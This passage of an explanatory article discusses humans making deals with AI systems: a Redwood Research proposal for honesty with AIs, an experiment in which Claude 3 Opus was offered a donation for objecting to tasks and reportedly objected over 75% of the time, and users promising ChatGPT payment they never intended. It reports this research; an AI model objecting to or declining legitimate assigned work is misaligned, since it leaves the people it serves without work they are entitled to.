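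### Human promises to AI systems

People who promise an AI something in return for its help are in the traveller's position once it has helped them. The AI has good reason to doubt them, because they control what it sees and remembers and often test it with invented situations. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that developers never deceive AIs about deals, choose a phrase they will use only when they are being honest, and compensate AIs that lose out by helping. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks, with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It took the offer more than 75% of the time, although the money had no more effect than a chance to take its objections to Fish. The researchers did donate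 $4,000. If the model couldn't tell whether they would pay, they had little policy reason to pay, but keeping their word may help later AIs to trust people. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should keep such promises anyway, and they object to users who promised ChatGPT $2,000 for a more thorough answer and never meant to pay.
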